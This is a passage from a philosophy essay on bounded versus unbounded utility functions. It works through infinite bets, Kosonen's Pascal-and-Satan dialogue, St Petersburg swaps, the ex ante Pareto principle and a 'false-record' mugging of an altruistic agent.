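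The scheme breaks down if the agent's utility can't rise by more than 100. Five tails in a row would win it 62 utils, and nobody can then offer it another 64. If the betting has to stop after five tosses, the agent has a 1-in-32 chance of keeping the 62 utils and otherwise loses 1, so the bets together are worth almost 1 util to it.

McGee's bets harm the agent only if there are infinitely many of them, as *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* admits. McGee answers that it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. One commenter compared the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians don't conclude that there must be a largest number, only that some series have no sum. This is fair for arithmetic, but an agent still has to decide whether to take the bets.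 Another commenter would keep unbounded utility and require large amounts of it to be sufficiently improbable. For example, if each planet is worth 1 util and the chance that there are exactly *n* planets is one in 2^n, the expected utility is only 2. The essay's writer objected that this requires very strange beliefs, which make large numbers improbable just for being large.

A finite case may be more persuasive. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers to toss a biased coin for Pascal. Tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, after which he will return with the same offer. Heads means an enormous number of happy planets. He would make about 20 million offers over a billion years, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write with ordinary exponents. Since he promises a million times Graham's number of planets,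 Pascal accepts, and calmly looks forward to the next visit. The old agent who pays its mugger wastes resources it had little use for. Pascal condemns everyone he knows to a billion years of torture, and by his own lights he is right to do so. (A high enough ceiling, with a low enough floor, would have the same effect.)

Kosonen also shows how an agent like Pascal can lose money over a pair of St Petersburg games like Russell's, one of which pays slightly more than the other. The agent holds a ticket for the better game. Once that game is played, whatever the result, the agent will want to pay $100 to swap its winnings for an unplayed ticket to the other game. It can foresee this, and since it prefers the ticket it has now, it pays $50 in advance to make the swap impossible.

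The person answering questions on LessWrong preferred utility with both an upper and a lower limit for a simpler reason. They thought some situations are so bad that a 99% chance of making things good is always worth a 1% chance of making them worse, however much worse. An agent whose utility has no lower limit would have to refuse that gamble if the worse outcome were bad enough.

### Better for everyone, but worse overall

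Another commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* pointed out that bounded utility has its own drawback, and cited Kosonen on a principle called ex ante Pareto. According to this principle, one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good *in prospect* for everyone and better in prospect for someone. "In prospect" means before anyone knows the outcome. A lottery ticket can be good for you in prospect even if it turns out to be worthless.

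Kosonen proves that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by applying a bounded function to total well-being. We can illustrate one of the cases with the function n/(n + 10). Alice can have 10 units of well-being for certain, or an even chance of 25 or 5. If she is the only person, the gamble is worth 0.524 and the certain option 0.500. If we assume that Alice has the same attitude to risk, the gamble is better for her. Now suppose there are other people, unaffected by her choice, who have 1,000 units between them if Alice would win the gamble and none if she would lose. The certain option is now worth 0.745 and the gamble only 0.662. The agent therefore chooses the certain option, which is worse for Alice in prospect and makes no difference to anyone else.

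Changing Alice's attitude to risk wouldn't help. Take a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower her well-being by the same amount. If the agent approved of it however well off everyone else was, each further step up in total well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and there could be no ceiling. With a ceiling, then, the agent must reject the gamble for some level of well-being among the others, and for a similar reason, with a floor, it must favour the gamble for some other level. Alice's own view of the gamble doesn't depend on how the others are doing, so the agent must sometimes overrule her. (If she is indifferent, a small bonus on the option that the agent rejects will give her a preference.)

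The same conflict arises in the false-record mugging. Suppose an altruist believes that the world has contained 10^12 units of well-being, but gives a probability of 10^-20 to its history books being forged and the true figure being 10. Its five dollars would give Alice 1 unit. A mugger promises to give her 2 units instead if the books are forged, and nothing if they are genuine. Even if the altruist is sure he will keep his word, this is a terrible deal for Alice, who would swap a certain benefit for a 10^-20 chance of twice as much. But the altruist values her 1 unit at only about 10^-23 utils if the books are genuine, and values the extra unit at 0.02 utils if they are forged. The expected gain from the offer is therefore about twenty times the expected loss, so the altruist pays the mugger, against the interests of the person it is trying to help.

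Some philosophers doubt that ex ante Pareto is true as it stands. Mongin (2017) objects that it applies even to "spurious unanimity", where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. For example, two people might both want a duel because each is sure of winning. This objection doesn't help the altruist, because nobody in the altruist's example disagrees about the probabilities.

Mahtani, in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle*, argues that the principle isn't well defined, because what it recommends can depend on how we pick people out. Suppose a lottery gives 3 units to either Ann or Bea, with equal chance, and nothing to the other, while the alternative gives them 1 unit each. The lottery is better in prospect for Ann and for Bea, since each can expect 1.5 units, but it is worse for "the loser". The altruist could similarly introduce Alice's neighbour Bob and consider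 the interests of "Bob if the books are genuine, otherwise Alice". Whoever that is can only gain from the payment, so paying is no longer worse for everyone affected, though the new description doesn't make paying any better for Alice.

An altruist who keeps a bounded utility function must also give up the economist John Harsanyi's well-known argument for adding up well-being. Harsanyi showed that if individual good and overall good both follow expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This sum is unbounded if there is no limit to how many people might exist. But Kosonen finds that ignoring small probabilities also violates ex ante Pareto, so this is no reason to prefer a threshold to a bounded function. The commenter who raised the objection thought that being money-pumped was probably worse.

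The problem also arises for an egoist, who has only one person to consider. Kosonen mentions a version of the principle, due to the philosopher John Broome, that applies to the different times in one life. If one option is at least as good for you as another at every time, and better at some time, it is better for you. The exponential agent with a record of 10,000 good years, and a 10^-20 probability that it has really had only 100, violates this too. It would give up a good day tomorrow for a day twice as good that it will get only if its record is false. This trade will almost certainly make tomorrow worse, and it leaves every other day of the agent's life the same. Anyone who thinks this agent is right to pay the mugger has to approve of the trade too, even though it offers no extra years of life.
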